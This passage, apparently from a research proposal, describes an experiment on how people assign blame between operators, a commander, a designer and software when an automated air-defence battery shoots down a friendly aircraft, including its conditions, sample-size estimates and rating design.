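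| Honestly believes it is a missile | Approves | Lets the countdown run, wanting the shot |
| Has doubts and accepts the risk | Approves | Lets the countdown run |
| Hasn't looked at the display | Approves by reflex | Doesn't notice the countdown |

Each participant would first read only one of these eight versions. Two more versions would include only the battery's log, with nothing about the operator's thoughts. If B got much less blame than A in the log-only versions but about the same when the operator's thoughts were known, the leniency would mostly reflect doubt about B's state of mind. If the gap remained when both operators knew the aircraft was friendly, it would more likely reflect a belief that allowing harm is less bad than causing it.

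The experiment would need about 80 participants per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.45 standard deviations between two versions. To detect whether stating the operator's thoughts halves that gap, it would need about 620 for each of the four versions involved. It would be worth including military officers as well as the public, since officers often run the inquiries.

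Participants would rate the operator, the commander, the designer and the software separately, so that blaming one more would not force them to blame another less. If the commander got more blame in exception mode and B got no less than A, participants would be treating the mode as adding responsibility. If B also got less, they might be treating it as moving responsibility from the operator to the commander. Participants would then read the matching version in the other mode and could revise their ratings, which would show whether they stood by any difference after noticing it.

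Finally, some participants would read that B had only half a second to abort, or had two other countdowns to handle. If participants blamed B as much in these cases as when B had 20 seconds and a single track, their judgements would be weak evidence of what an operator deserves.
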